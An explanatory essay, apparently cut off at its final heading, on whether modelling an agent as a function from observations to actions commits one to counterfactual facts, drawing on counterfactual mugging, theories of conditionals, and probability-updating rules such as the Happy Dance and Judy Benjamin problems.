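# Does modelling an agent as a function of its observations commit one to counterfactual facts?

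## What does it mean to model an agent as a function of its observations?

Decision theorists, economists and computer scientists often describe an agent by a rule that gives an action for each thing the agent might observe. A thermostat, for example, has a heater setting for every temperature reading. The rule is a function A, where A(obs) = act means that the agent takes the action act on observing obs. The function covers every possible observation, but any actual agent makes only a few of them, so most of the function concerns situations that never arise.

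Suppose a coin lands heads, and a theorist modelling the person who watched it writes A(tails) = pay. This looks like a claim that the person would have paid if the coin had landed tails. Philosophers disagree about whether there are facts of this kind. If using the notation commits one to such facts, those who deny them cannot use it unless they explain what else they mean by it.

### Observations, actions, policies and programs

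An observation is whatever information reaches the agent before it acts, such as the sight of a coin lying heads up. An action is what the agent then does. For an agent that watches one coin toss, two lines of program are enough:

    if observation == "heads": return "wait"
    if observation == "tails": return "pay"

These lines are the agent's source code. The agent's policy is the complete assignment of actions to observations that the code implements, which here is to wait on heads and pay on tails. Different programs can implement the same policy. Swapping the lines changes the program but not the policy, as does adding ten thousand lines of deliberation about money that lead to the same two results. But a deterministic program that halts on every input implements exactly one policy.

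If the coin lands heads, the first line applies and the agent waits. If a programmer had changed the second line to return "refuse" before the toss, the policy would be different, but the coin, the observation and the action would be the same. An observer could tell the two programs apart by reading the second line, but not by watching the agent's behaviour alone.

With n possible observations and k possible actions, there are kⁿ policies, so two observations and two actions give four. If an agent observes repeatedly, its policy has to assign an action to every history of observations, and the part left unused in a single run grows quickly with the number of observations. An agent that watches ten coin tosses and acts after each one has 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 possible histories, but a single run takes it through only ten of them. Its actions in that run neither confirm nor contradict the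 policy's other 2,036 entries.

A statement's ontological commitments are what must exist, or be the case, for it to be true. Anyone who says that a letter in the drawer is unsigned is committed to there being a letter in the drawer. Anyone who asserts A(tails) = pay about an agent that saw heads is committed at least to a function, which is just a set of pairs, here (heads, wait) and (tails, pay). Few people object to sets of pairs. But the set with (tails, refuse) in place of (tails, pay) also exists, and the theorist has picked one of the two as this agent's function. The dispute is over whether a fact about what the agent would have done makes that choice correct.

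### Indicative and counterfactual conditionals

English has two kinds of if-sentence that can look almost alike. In a standard example from 1970, the philosopher Ernest Adams compared "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" with "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". The first is an indicative conditional, a statement about what is actually the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) explains that it is true because somebody killed Kennedy, so if Oswald did not, another person did. The second is a counterfactual conditional. As far as we know, it is false, because Oswald acted alone and without him nobody would have killed Kennedy that day. A person can therefore consistently accept the first sentence and reject the second.

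The two also behave differently once the speaker has ruled the condition out. "Bob never danced; if Bob danced, Leland danced" sounds confused, while "Bob never danced; if he had danced, Leland would have danced" sounds fine. Similarly, it would be strange for an agent that has seen heads to say "the coin landed heads, and if it landed tails, I paid", but it can properly say that it would have paid if the coin had landed tails.

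The word "counterfactual" is a little misleading, since the condition need not be false. A doctor might argue that Jones took arsenic by saying that if he had, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now. The difficulty for models of agents comes from conditions that did not hold, so "counterfactual fact" here means a fact about what would have happened under such a condition. Realists about counterfactuals hold that there are such facts, and non-realists deny it.

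Ordinary speech supports realism. People call a wine glass fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a natural account of what they mean is that it would break if someone did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this account of dispositions controversial but also the usual starting point. A policy closely resembles a list of dispositions, one for each observation.

Doubts about realism often begin with a problem Nelson Goodman described in 1947. Suppose nobody strikes a match, and we claim that it would have lit if someone had. The claim relies on background facts, such as that there was oxygen in the room, the match was dry, and there was little wind. It cannot rely on all the actual facts, because one of them is that the match did not light. Goodman's problem was to say which facts to keep. Keeping those that would still have held if someone had struck the match is circular, because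 it relies on another counterfactual. In the coin case, a realist will probably want to keep the agent's program and give up the fact that the coin landed heads, which gives a clear verdict. Non-realists question, among other things, whether anything beyond convenience supports that choice.

Logicians write counterfactuals with David Lewis's symbol, □→. The observation counterfactual obs □→ act is a basic statement that the agent would do act if it observed obs. This statement is true or false even if the agent never observes obs.

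### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post that others were discussing by March 2009, describes a thought experiment in which an agent's payoff depends on an observation it does not make. A being called Omega, which predicts people's decisions reliably and never lies, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000 only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The agent knows the rules by the time Omega asks, and Nesov stipulates that the deal will never be repeated, so the agent gains nothing from a reputation for paying.

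Seen from before the toss, there are two policies to compare, because heads leaves the agent nothing to decide. The values are:

- pay on tails: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
- refuse on tails: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

By this calculation, paying is a much better policy than refusing. But once the coin lands tails, the agent knows it can no longer get the $10,000. Paying would now lose it $100 for nothing in return, so an agent that uses what it has just learned refuses to pay.

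Decision theorists call this second way of reasoning updateful because the agent updates its beliefs on what it observes, then evaluates the available actions. An updateless agent evaluates whole policies using the beliefs it held before observing anything, then does what the best policy prescribes for whatever it observes. Both can use the same formula. If t is the probability of tails, the policy of paying is worth (1 − t) × $10,000 − t × $100. The updateless agent keeps t = 0.5 even after seeing tails and calculates a value of $4,950. The updateful agent, having seen tails, sets t = 1 and calculates a value of −$100. Before the toss, the policy would still be worth $1 if the coin were biased to land tails 99 times in 100.

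An updateful agent that heard about the game early enough could make sure that it would later choose to pay. In Nesov's example, the agent signs a contract with a third party under which it forfeits $1,000 if it doesn't pay Omega. If the coin landed tails, it would then pay Omega $100 to avoid losing $1,000. Nesov rules this out by having the agent learn of the game only after the coin has landed.

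Readers of *Counterfactual Mugging* disagreed about whether to pay once the coin has landed. One argued that the deal is unique and the coin has already landed, so handing over $100 now cannot raise the chance of a payment that Omega has already decided against. Another argued that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays in this situation should pay when it arises. A third proposed a rival predictor, No-mega, which asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If the agent expects to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. The updateless recommendation therefore depends heavily on the agent's initial beliefs.

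Whether or not the agent should pay on tails, its winnings on heads depend on what it would have done on tails. Omega asks for nothing on heads and the agent does nothing, but $10,000 is at stake. In terms of the two-line program, the money depends on the second line in a run where only the first line applies. Nesov writes that Omega "can compute the counterfactual truth", so his statement of the problem assumes that there is such a truth.

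### Three representations and a claim about them

Three formulas are candidates for expressing the agent's response to tails:

- The function representation, A(tails) = pay, treats the agent as a function that assigns one action to every possible observation, whether or not the agent makes it, and states that the action for tails is paying.
- The material-conditional representation, tails → pay, states that either the coin does not land tails or the agent pays.
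- The conditional-probability representation, P(pay | tails), is the probability that the agent pays given that the coin lands tails, usually defined as P(pay and tails) divided by P(tails).

The arrow in the second formula is material implication, the "if" of elementary logic. A material conditional is false only when its condition holds and its consequent fails, so this one is true whenever the coin lands heads. It is therefore much weaker than the counterfactual tails □→ pay.

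All three formulas go from an observation to an action. Most discussion of conditionals in decision theory is instead about how an action leads to its consequence, as in "if I pay, I will be $100 poorer". Causal decision theory, for instance, on one prominent account advises choosing the action that would most likely bring about good outcomes if one were to do it. "If I see tails, I pay" reverses that order, because the state of the world is in the if-clause and the agent's choice follows from it. Someone could believe that there are facts about what would have followed from an action not taken, but doubt that there are facts about what the agent would have done on an observation it did not make, or vice versa.

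The question about the function representation came out of a discussion that began with the consequences of an agent's actions. In April 2020 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher on rational agents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a critique of logical counterfactuals, suppositions that a fixed computation gives an output other than its actual one. An agent that knows its own source code seems to need them, because the code determines what it will do and makes every other action logically impossible. One alternative Taylor offered was non-realism, the view that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. On that view, an agent that is still unsure what it will do can use material conditionals to reason from its possible actions to their consequences.

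Abram Demski, a researcher at the same institute, replied in the comments that material conditionals were a poor way to work out non-realism. To link observation and action, he wrote, one could replace obs → act with A(obs) = act, but that was close to having counterfactuals already. Taylor used the Oswald pair to answer that reasoning on the supposition that A(obs) = act still uses an indicative conditional, like the first of the pair, not a counterfactual.

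Demski disagreed, arguing that putting something into functional form "imputes a causal/counterfactual structure". If the agent is a computer program, he said, the function A contains all the information about what the agent would do if it observed different things, and treating the program as such a function means taking on an ontological commitment to those counterfactuals. His example was counterfactual mugging, with the agent looking at a coin that has landed heads and not yet knowing whether Omega will pay. His criterion was that a real counterfactual can be true or false whether or not its condition is met. By that criterion, he classed A(tails) = pay as a realist representation and the other two as apparently acceptable to a non-realist.

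The claim affects more than notation, because updateless reasoning consists of comparing policies, and a policy is by definition a function from observations to actions. If Demski is right, a non-realist who assigns the policy of paying a value of $4,950 has assumed, in setting up the comparison, the kind of fact that non-realism denies.

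## Which representations assume counterfactual facts?

Demski's criterion for a real counterfactual, from the comments under Taylor's *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020), can be used to test a formula. The test is whether the formula could still be either true or false if the agent does not make the observation. If it could, anyone who asserts the formula seems to be making a claim about a situation that never arose.

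Suppose the coin in counterfactual mugging is fair and there is a 0.6 chance that the agent is one that pays on tails. Someone who thinks there are no facts about what the agent would have done has three cases to consider:

- heads: 0.5
- tails, and the agent pays: 0.3
- tails, and the agent refuses: 0.2

A realist divides heads in two, according to what the agent would have done on tails:

- heads, and the agent would have paid: 0.3
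- heads, and the agent would have refused: 0.2
- tails, and the agent pays: 0.3
- tails, and the agent refuses: 0.2

Before the toss, the material conditional tails → pay has a probability of 0.8, because it is true in every case except the one where the agent sees tails and refuses. P(pay | tails) is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The statement A(tails) = pay is true in the two cases where the agent pays or would have paid, so its probability is also 0.6. A theorist who learns how the coin landed removes the cases that did not happen and divides the probabilities of the rest by 0.5.

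| | Before the toss | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material conditional | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Conditional probability | 0.6 | 0/0 (undefined) | 0.6 |
| Function | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

After tails, the three representations agree. Demski pointed this out for the material conditional, since once an agent has updated on the observation, learning obs → act is the same as learning act. After heads, the material conditional is certain and the conditional probability is undefined, but A(tails) = pay can still be true or false. This is why Demski classed only the function representation as realist.

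A non-realist cannot get the same result by using another statement about the three cases. Any statement that behaves like A(tails) = pay has to be true where the agent sees tails and pays, and false where it sees tails and refuses. Counting it as true on heads makes it the material conditional, with a probability of 0.8, while counting it as false on heads makes it "the coin lands tails and the agent pays", with a probability of 0.3. No combination of the three cases adds up to 0.6.

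### How good is the test?

Demski's statement of his criterion uses the word "independently", which could suggest that learning how the coin landed must not change the probability of a real counterfactual. The function has this property in the table only because the example assumes that paying agents are as common on heads as on tails.

Suppose instead that the theorist walks into one of two casinos at random. In the first, the coin lands heads 80% of the time and 20% of the agents pay on tails. In the second, the coin lands heads 20% of the time and 70% of the agents pay on tails. The three cases without counterfactual facts (heads, tails and pay, tails and refuse) still have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. But heads now makes it more likely that the theorist is in the first casino, where most agents would refuse on tails. The 0.5 for heads therefore splits into 0.15 for agents who would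 have paid on tails and 0.35 for agents who would have refused. The probability that A(tails) = pay is 0.45 before the toss, 0.3 after heads and 0.6 after tails.

The coin and the policy are now correlated, but the function is still a realist representation. The test therefore has to be about logical possibility. It must be logically possible for the conditional to be true and for it to be false, whether the coin lands heads or tails. The material conditional still fails because it cannot be false when the coin lands heads.

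Even on this reading, a formula can meet the criterion without being a counterfactual. "It is raining in Oslo" can be true or false however the coin lands, and so can "the second line of the agent's program returns pay", which only describes the program's text. The test shows that the material conditional cannot express a real counterfactual. To show that A(tails) = pay does express one, Demski must also argue that it concerns what the agent would have done.

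The test also fits conditional probabilities poorly, because a conditional probability is a number and cannot be true or false. Demski described P(act | obs) as undefined when the observation is false. Strictly, it is undefined when the observation has a probability of zero, which happens only after someone has updated. If the coin has landed heads but the theorist has not looked, P(pay | tails) is still 0.6. If a fairly reliable witness then says it was heads, and the theorist's probability for tails falls to 0.01, the ratio is 0.006/0.01, which is 0.6 again. The value disappears only when the theorist becomes certain. An updateless agent goes on using its prior probability of 0.5 for tails, so it never has to divide by zero. (Some philosophers also define conditional probabilities without the ratio.)

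Another doubt is whether the function's 0.6 after heads describes the world at all, since it might only measure what the theorist doesn't know. Richard Bradley, in *Multidimensional Possible-world Semantics for Conditionals* (2012), discusses a proposal by Richard Jeffrey and Robert Stalnaker that would work this way. They give a conditional the value 1 where its condition and consequent are both true, 0 where the condition is true and the consequent false, and the speaker's own conditional probability everywhere else. In the coin example, "if tails, pay" would have the value 0.6 on heads, and its expected value before the toss would be:

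0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6

After heads it would still be 0.6. These numbers match the function's, but they come from the three-case list, which doesn't split heads into two cases. So a theorist's remaining uncertainty about whether A(tails) = pay is weak evidence that they believe in a counterfactual fact.

Bradley objects that this proposal makes the meaning of a conditional depend on the speaker's beliefs, although people seem to use conditionals to argue about how things are. Bradley also objects that it can give the wrong value. Suppose a coin is either two-headed or two-tailed, nobody knows which, and nobody tosses it. If it is two-tailed, "it would have landed heads" should have the value 0, but the proposal gives it 0.5. The same problem arises for an agent whose deterministic program refuses to pay on tails. The theorist may be 60% confident that it would have paid, but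 the program seems to settle that it wouldn't have. The ignorance reading is most plausible when nothing about the agent settles what it would have done.

### One action for every observation

A function has exactly one value for every argument, so a theorist who models an agent as a function of its observations assumes that for each observation there is exactly one action the agent would take. If the agent can only pay or refuse, then either tails □→ pay or tails □→ refuse must be true.

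The general principle is conditional excluded middle, which says that for any condition and any outcome, if the condition held, the outcome would occur, or if the condition held, the outcome would not occur. It is stronger than ordinary excluded middle, which guarantees only that the agent either pays or doesn't in each situation where it sees tails. This leaves open that it pays in some of those situations and refuses in others. With more than two actions, the function requires the principle that if an agent would do one of several things, there is a particular one it would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* treats this principle as equivalent to conditional excluded middle, given a few basic rules for counterfactuals.

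Stalnaker accepted the principle and David Lewis rejected it, although their theories of counterfactuals are otherwise very similar. Both use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. In both theories, a counterfactual is true if its consequent is true in the worlds closest to ours where its condition holds. Lewis allowed worlds to tie for closest, but Stalnaker did not, so for him the consequent is either true or false in the single closest world.

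Lewis's example, taken from W. V. Quine, is about the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian or Verdi French? A world where both are Italian seems no closer to ours than one where both are French. According to Lewis, it is therefore false that Bizet would have been Italian, and also false that he would not have been. *Talking about worlds* notes that Lewis conceded that denying both sounds like a contradiction. Stalnaker replied that "closest" is vague, and that each way of making it precise makes one answer true. On his view, one or the other is therefore true, even though it is indeterminate which.

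For agents, the disagreement matters most when the program is random. Suppose an agent runs this code:

    if observation == "heads": return "wait"
    if observation == "tails":
        if toss_second_coin() == "heads": return "pay"
        else: return "refuse"

The first coin lands heads, so the agent waits and never tosses the second coin. On Lewis's view, there is no action the agent would have taken on tails, since it pays in some of the closest worlds where it sees tails and refuses in others. On Stalnaker's view, it would have paid or it would have refused, but nothing determines which. Omega rewards the agent only if it would have paid, and it is clear how that rule applies here only if one of the two counterfactuals is determinately true.

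Perhaps the best argument for conditional excluded middle is about probability. Most people would say there is a 50% chance that a fair coin nobody flipped would have landed heads, and they would presumably say the same about tails. The two conditionals can't both be true, so the probability that one or the other is true is 100%. Santorio, in *Conditional Excluded Middle in Informational Semantics*, proves more generally that if the probability of a conditional is always the corresponding conditional probability, every instance of the principle is certain. On Lewis's view, by contrast, "the agent would have paid" is false, and it would still be false if the agent refused only when a thousand tosses in a row came up heads. Bradley considers it a weakness of Lewis's theory that it makes many highly probable conditionals false.

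Lewis's side can appeal to the word "might". It seems right that the agent might have paid on tails and that it might have refused. Lewis thought "it might have refused" means that it is not the case that it would have paid. On that reading, "it would have paid" and "it would have refused" are both false. Stalnaker took "might" to express uncertainty about the whole conditional, so that "it might have refused" means roughly "for all we know, it would have refused". Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, sided with Lewis, arguing that denying a counterfactual differs from asserting one with the opposite consequent. That difference lets Lewis call both statements false and still hold that every statement is either true or false.

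The theorist can avoid the dispute by changing what the function returns. If A(tails) is a probability distribution over actions, its single value for the agent with the second coin is "pay with probability 0.5", and Lewis can agree that this would have been the probability. The theorist can also make the result of the second toss part of the function's input. The function then returns a definite action for each result, but to know what the agent would have done on tails, we would still need to know how an untossed coin would have landed.

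Suppose an agent runs a deterministic program, and runs the same program on the same input in all the closest worlds where it sees tails. Then it does the same thing in all of those worlds, and Lewis gets the same answer as Stalnaker. So a realist about counterfactuals can accept the function representation for some agents and reject it for others.

### Bradley's pairs of worlds

Bradley's 2012 paper gives a formal theory of the realist's four cases, starting from a problem about indicative conditionals. Ernest Adams had proposed that the probability of "if A, then B" is the conditional probability of B given A, and psychological evidence broadly supports him. But Lewis and others proved that this cannot hold in general if the meaning of a conditional is just a set of possible worlds. A small version of this problem arises in the coin example, where no set of the three original cases has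 a probability of 0.6.

Bradley's solution is to evaluate sentences at pairs of worlds. The first member of a pair is the actual world, and the second is the world that is or would be actual on some supposition, which he calls the counter-actual world. The first member gives the facts and the second gives what he calls the counter-facts. For the supposition that the coin lands tails, the pairs and their probabilities are:

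| Actual world | Agent pays in the counter-actual world | Agent refuses in the counter-actual world |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Tails, agent pays | 0.3 | excluded |
| Tails, agent refuses | excluded | 0.2 |

A principle called Centring excludes two of the pairs. If the coin actually lands tails, supposing that it lands tails changes nothing, so the counter-actual world is the actual one. So an agent that saw tails and refused is not one that would have paid on tails. The function representation has the same consequence, because A(tails) cannot differ from what the agent does when it sees tails. Centring is a little controversial because it lets us infer "if someone had flipped the coin, it would have landed heads" from "someone flipped the coin and it landed heads". This sounds odd to many people, but Lewis and Stalnaker both accepted such inferences.

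A factual sentence such as "the coin landed heads" corresponds to one or more rows of the table, while a conditional corresponds to a column. "If tails, pay" is true at the pairs in the first column, whose probabilities add up to 0.6. The material conditional is true at every pair in the heads row and at the pair where the agent sees tails and pays, for a total probability of 0.8.

Since every pair is in one column or the other, conditional excluded middle holds automatically. Bradley defends this by saying that each pair is a maximally specific description of how things are and how they would be. The facts about Bizet and Verdi may not determine which nationality they would have shared, but he thinks there must still be a counter-fact that does. Someone who shares Lewis's intuition will probably reply that this assumes what is in dispute, because the pairs cannot represent a supposition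 without a definite outcome.

To handle more than one supposition, Bradley replaces pairs with longer lists that contain the actual world and one counter-actual world for each supposition. These lists are very close to policies. If the suppositions are that the agent sees heads and that it sees tails, the agent's actions in the counter-actual worlds form a complete assignment of actions to observations, so removing everything else from the list leaves a policy.

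Bradley prefers a view on which the facts determine some counter-facts and only constrain others. He rejects the view that the two are completely independent, because then whether sugar would dissolve in a cup of coffee would have nothing to do with whether someone actually added it and it dissolved. He also rejects the view that the facts determine all the counter-facts. If they did, they would settle whether the Allies would have lost the Second World War had Hitler captured Moscow, and no amount of evidence seems able to settle that. A deterministic agent seems to resemble the sugar case, in that the facts determine what it would have done, while the agent with the second coin is closer to the Moscow case.

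Bradley's theory also helps with Taylor's suggestion that A(obs) = act involves an indicative conditional. He argues that for indicatives, the probability of the outcome on the supposition must be the same whether or not the condition actually holds. This gives Adams's result, so in the casino example "if the coin landed tails, the agent paid" has a probability of 0.6. For counterfactuals, he considers Brian Skyrms's rule, which averages the chance of the outcome across the possible set-ups, weighted by their probabilities before anything is supposed. If the chances in the two casinos are 20% and 70%, this gives 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.45. The probability of A(tails) = pay was also 0.45, so the function behaves like the counterfactual here. This supports Demski, but we would expect the same number if A(tails) = pay were just a fact about which program the agent runs.

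Bradley thinks both realists and anti-realists can accept his theory. Realists can treat the counter-facts as features of the world that people can investigate, while anti-realists can treat them as "merely a formal device to support a compositional semantics", that is, a way of working out the meaning of complex sentences from their parts. He compares the anti-realist view with moral subjectivism, on which moral claims are true or false because of the attitudes of the person making them. Conditionals might similarly be true partly because of a person's policies for changing their beliefs. Stalnaker (1984) had already suggested that conditional propositions are projections of such policies onto the world.

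Realists need not think that counter-facts exist in addition to the ordinary facts. *Humean supervenience and multidimensional semantics* (2014) argues that Bradley's theory is compatible with the view that conditionals supervene on non-modal facts, meaning that two worlds cannot differ in which conditionals are true without differing in what actually happens in them. On that view, if the agent would have paid in one heads-world and refused in another, the two worlds must differ in some ordinary way, such as in the second line of the agent's program.

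## Which representation lets an agent evaluate a policy?

An updateless agent has to evaluate each policy before it observes anything. In counterfactual mugging this is easy, because Nesov stipulates what Omega pays each kind of agent. More often, an agent only has beliefs about what it will observe and do, and it has to use them to predict the results of following a policy. The usual way is to condition on the policy, discarding the outcomes that conflict with it and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. The three representations are three ways of stating the policy, and they can lead to different decisions.

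### The Happy Dance problem

Demski showed this with a small example in *The Happy Dance Problem* (2017), a post whose ideas he credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, who worked with him on decision theory. An agent might get a pile of money. If it does, it can do a happy dance or not, and it would rather not, because dancing is embarrassing. Before finding out about the money, it has these beliefs:

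| Outcome | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No money | 0.5 | $0 |
| Money, no dance | 0.1 | $1,000 |
| Money, dance | 0.4 | $900 |

Nothing in the story makes getting the money depend on dancing, so not dancing seems obviously right. It is worth 0.5 × $1,000 = $500, while dancing is worth 0.5 × $900 = $450. Updateful reasoning gives the same answer, since an agent that already has the money prefers $1,000 to $900.

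Suppose the agent expresses its policies as material conditionals. The conditional money → dance is false only if the agent gets the money and doesn't dance. Discarding that outcome leaves a total probability of 0.9, so the chance of money becomes 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and dancing is worth $400. Money → no dance is false only if the agent gets the money and dances. Discarding that outcome leaves 0.6, so the chance of money becomes 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, and not dancing is worth about $167. The agent dances because refusing to dance seems to make the money less likely.

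This method mishandles the outcome without money. Both material conditionals are true in that outcome, so it keeps its full weight of 0.5 in both calculations. But the weight of the outcomes with money is split between the two policies, 0.4 for dancing and 0.1 for not dancing. As a result, whichever action the agent considers less likely seems to keep the money away.

These two conditionals cannot be the agent's two policies. The agent has exactly one of the policies, so its overall probability of money must be an average of its probabilities under each. But the overall probability is 0.5, which is higher than both 0.44 and 0.17. The problem is general. *Learning 'If'* (McNamara 2024) cites a proof by Karl Popper and David Miller that conditioning on a material conditional never makes its antecedent more probable.

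The size of the error depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to dance if it gets the money. If it thinks dancing and not dancing are equally likely, the same method values dancing at $300 and not dancing at $333, which is at least the right order. Once the probability of dancing is above about 0.54, the method values dancing more. Expecting to dance therefore gives the agent a reason to dance, although neither the money nor the embarrassment has changed.

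### Changing beliefs as little as possible

Garrabrant had already looked for a better way to condition on "the agent takes this action if it makes this observation". His approach was to find the new beliefs that satisfy the condition but otherwise differ as little as possible from the old ones. He measured the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is

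D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) × log(P(i)/Q(i)),

where the sum runs over every outcome i. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive if they are not. It is infinite if Q gives a probability of zero to something that P treats as possible. D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) are usually different numbers, which *Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics* (2024) links to an asymmetry in Bayesian updating itself.

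If P is the agent's old distribution and Q its new one, there are at least three ways to carry out Garrabrant's idea:

- Minimise D(Q‖P), with Q(act | obs) equal to 1.
- Minimise D(P‖Q), with Q(act | obs) equal to x, and let x approach 1.
- Minimise D(P‖Q), with Q(obs and not act) equal to x, and let x approach 0.

The rules that use D(P‖Q) approach certainty gradually because the divergence would be infinite if they required certainty from the start. All three rules reduce to ordinary conditioning when the agent learns only that an event happened.

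Garrabrant compared the representations on a case with two observations and two actions, in which each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. The agent conditions on taking action 1 if it makes observation 1.

| | Obs. 1, act 1 | Obs. 1, act 2 | Obs. 2, act 1 | Obs. 2, act 2 | Total for obs. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Minimise D(Q‖P) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
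| Minimise D(P‖Q), Q(act \| obs) → 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Minimise D(P‖Q), Q(obs and not act) → 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Two of the rules, like the material conditional, exclude one combination and share its probability among the other three. Garrabrant thought that choosing an action shouldn't change the probability of the observation that comes before it, so he preferred the rule that keeps that probability at 1/2. We can call this the conditional-probability rule, because it pushes the conditional probability of the action towards 1. He regarded it as the correct way to condition on the conditional, and the rule that sends Q(obs and not act) to 0 as a way to condition on the material implication.

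The direction of the divergence matters because the total adds a measure of the change in the observations' probabilities to an average of the changes in the agent's behaviour on each observation. In D(P‖Q), this average is weighted by the old probabilities of the observations, so shifting those probabilities only adds to the total. In D(Q‖P), it is weighted by the new probabilities, so the agent can reduce the weight on a large change in its behaviour by making the corresponding observation less likely.

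In the Happy Dance problem, the conditional-probability rule leaves the chance of money at 0.5 and sets P(dance | money) to 1 for dancing or 0 for not dancing. It correctly assigns a value of $450 to dancing and $500 to not dancing.

### Judy Benjamin

Philosophers had been arguing about a similar choice of rules since 1981, when Bas van Fraassen published the Judy Benjamin problem. Judy, a soldier, is lost in a region with a Red half and a Blue half. Each half contains a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area, and she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. Her captain then tells her by radio that if she is in the Red half, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters area, and the radio goes dead before she can learn anything else.

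If Judy minimises D(Q‖P), her probability of being in Blue territory rises from 0.5 to about 0.53, although most people would say that what the captain said tells her nothing about whether she is in Red or Blue territory. It would rise by the same amount if the odds were 3 to 1 in favour of the Second Company area, so she becomes more confident of being in Blue territory whichever area the odds favour. If the captain rules out the Second Company area of Red territory, the probability of Blue rises to 2/3. This is Garrabrant's uniform example again, with quadrants in place of combinations of observation and action.

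Minimising D(P‖Q) instead leaves the probability of Red at 1/2. The two Red quadrants get 3/8 and 1/8, and each Blue quadrant stays at 1/4. Adams conditionalization, a rule Bradley proposed in 2005, gives the same numbers. McNamara explains that it satisfies three requirements van Fraassen set out: the probability of Headquarters given Red becomes 3/4, the probability of Red stays the same, and Judy's beliefs within each Red quadrant and within Blue territory do not change.

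Not everyone accepts that the probability of Red should stay the same, and van Fraassen later gave up that requirement. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) defends the method that changes this probability, arguing that an intuitive approach to Judy's case supports it after all. In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, Douven and Romeijn (2009) followed Bradley in arguing that Jeffrey's rule, a standard extension of conditioning to uncertain evidence, can solve the problem. But they later said that Adams conditionalization does not cover every case of learning a conditional. McNamara cites one of their examples, in which hearing a conditional should apparently make its condition more likely.

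Another response is to keep ordinary conditioning but apply it to a more detailed set of possibilities. In *Probability Update*, Grove and Halpern (2013) argued that simple conditioning then gives Judy the intuitive answer, and that minimising the divergence is easier to apply but can give unsatisfactory results. According to *Updating Probabilities* (2014), Judy's probabilities for the two Blue quadrants both remain at 1/4 in their more detailed space.

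McNamara's version of this response uses sequences of possible worlds, which are closely related to Bradley's lists. The first world in a sequence is the actual one, and "if A, then C" is true if C holds in the first world where A holds. The probability of a sequence is the probability of drawing its worlds in that order without replacement. In the Happy Dance problem, the sequences that start with no money have a total probability of 0.5. For 0.4 of that 0.5, the next world is one where the agent gets the money and dances, so "if money, dance" is true. For the other 0.1, it is false. Conditioning on "if money, dance" keeps 0.4 with money and 0.4 without it, so the chance of money is still 0.5.

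On McNamara's account, this happens for every simple conditional. If the probability of "if A, then C" equals P(C | A), and the conditional agrees with C wherever A is true, then:

P(if A, then C) = P(A and C)/P(A) = P(A and "if A, then C")/P(A) = P("if A, then C" | A)

Learning A therefore doesn't change the probability of the conditional, and learning the conditional doesn't change the probability of A. (The sequences avoid the proofs by Lewis and others against the first assumption.) This independence is good for Judy and the happy dancer, but bad for an agent whose policy affects what it observes.

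### When the observation depends on the policy

Newcomb's problem with a transparent box is a case of this kind. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the usual payoffs. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicts that the agent would take only box B on seeing both boxes full, and is otherwise empty. The agent can see into both boxes before choosing to take box B alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). In the original problem, box B is opaque.

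Suppose the agent looks and sees the million. Taking both boxes gives it $1,001,000, while taking one gives it $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), show that causal decision theory recommends taking both. So does evidential decision theory, which evaluates actions by the outcomes they are evidence for, provided the agent did not start out certain that it would one-box. Omega can predict this, so agents that follow either theory find box B empty. Yudkowsky and Soares favour a theory on which the agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure, given the sight of a full box, returned "one-box". An agent that follows this theory takes one box and gets the million.

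Choosing between policies instead of actions isn't enough, because if the agent conditions on having seen the full box before it compares policies, two-boxing on a full box still comes out $1,000 ahead. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) makes this point to explain why it prefers the word "updatelessness" to "policy-selection". It suggests treating all these decision theories as ways to calculate the expected utility of following a decision rule, where some theories condition on the current observation and others don't.

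The conditional-probability rule fails even though it does not condition on the observation. Let f be the probability, before the agent looks, that box B is full. The rule keeps f the same whichever policy the agent considers, so it gives two-boxing on a full box an expected value f × $1,000 higher than one-boxing. It recommends two-boxing for any f above zero, however reliable Omega is. Garrabrant saw this problem and suggested treating the copy of the agent in Omega's head as a second instance of the agent. If the agent changes the conditional probabilities for both instances at once, the copy's behaviour can change what the real agent is likely to see. He found this unsatisfying because the agent would need to know in advance where all its copies are.

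### Observation counterfactuals

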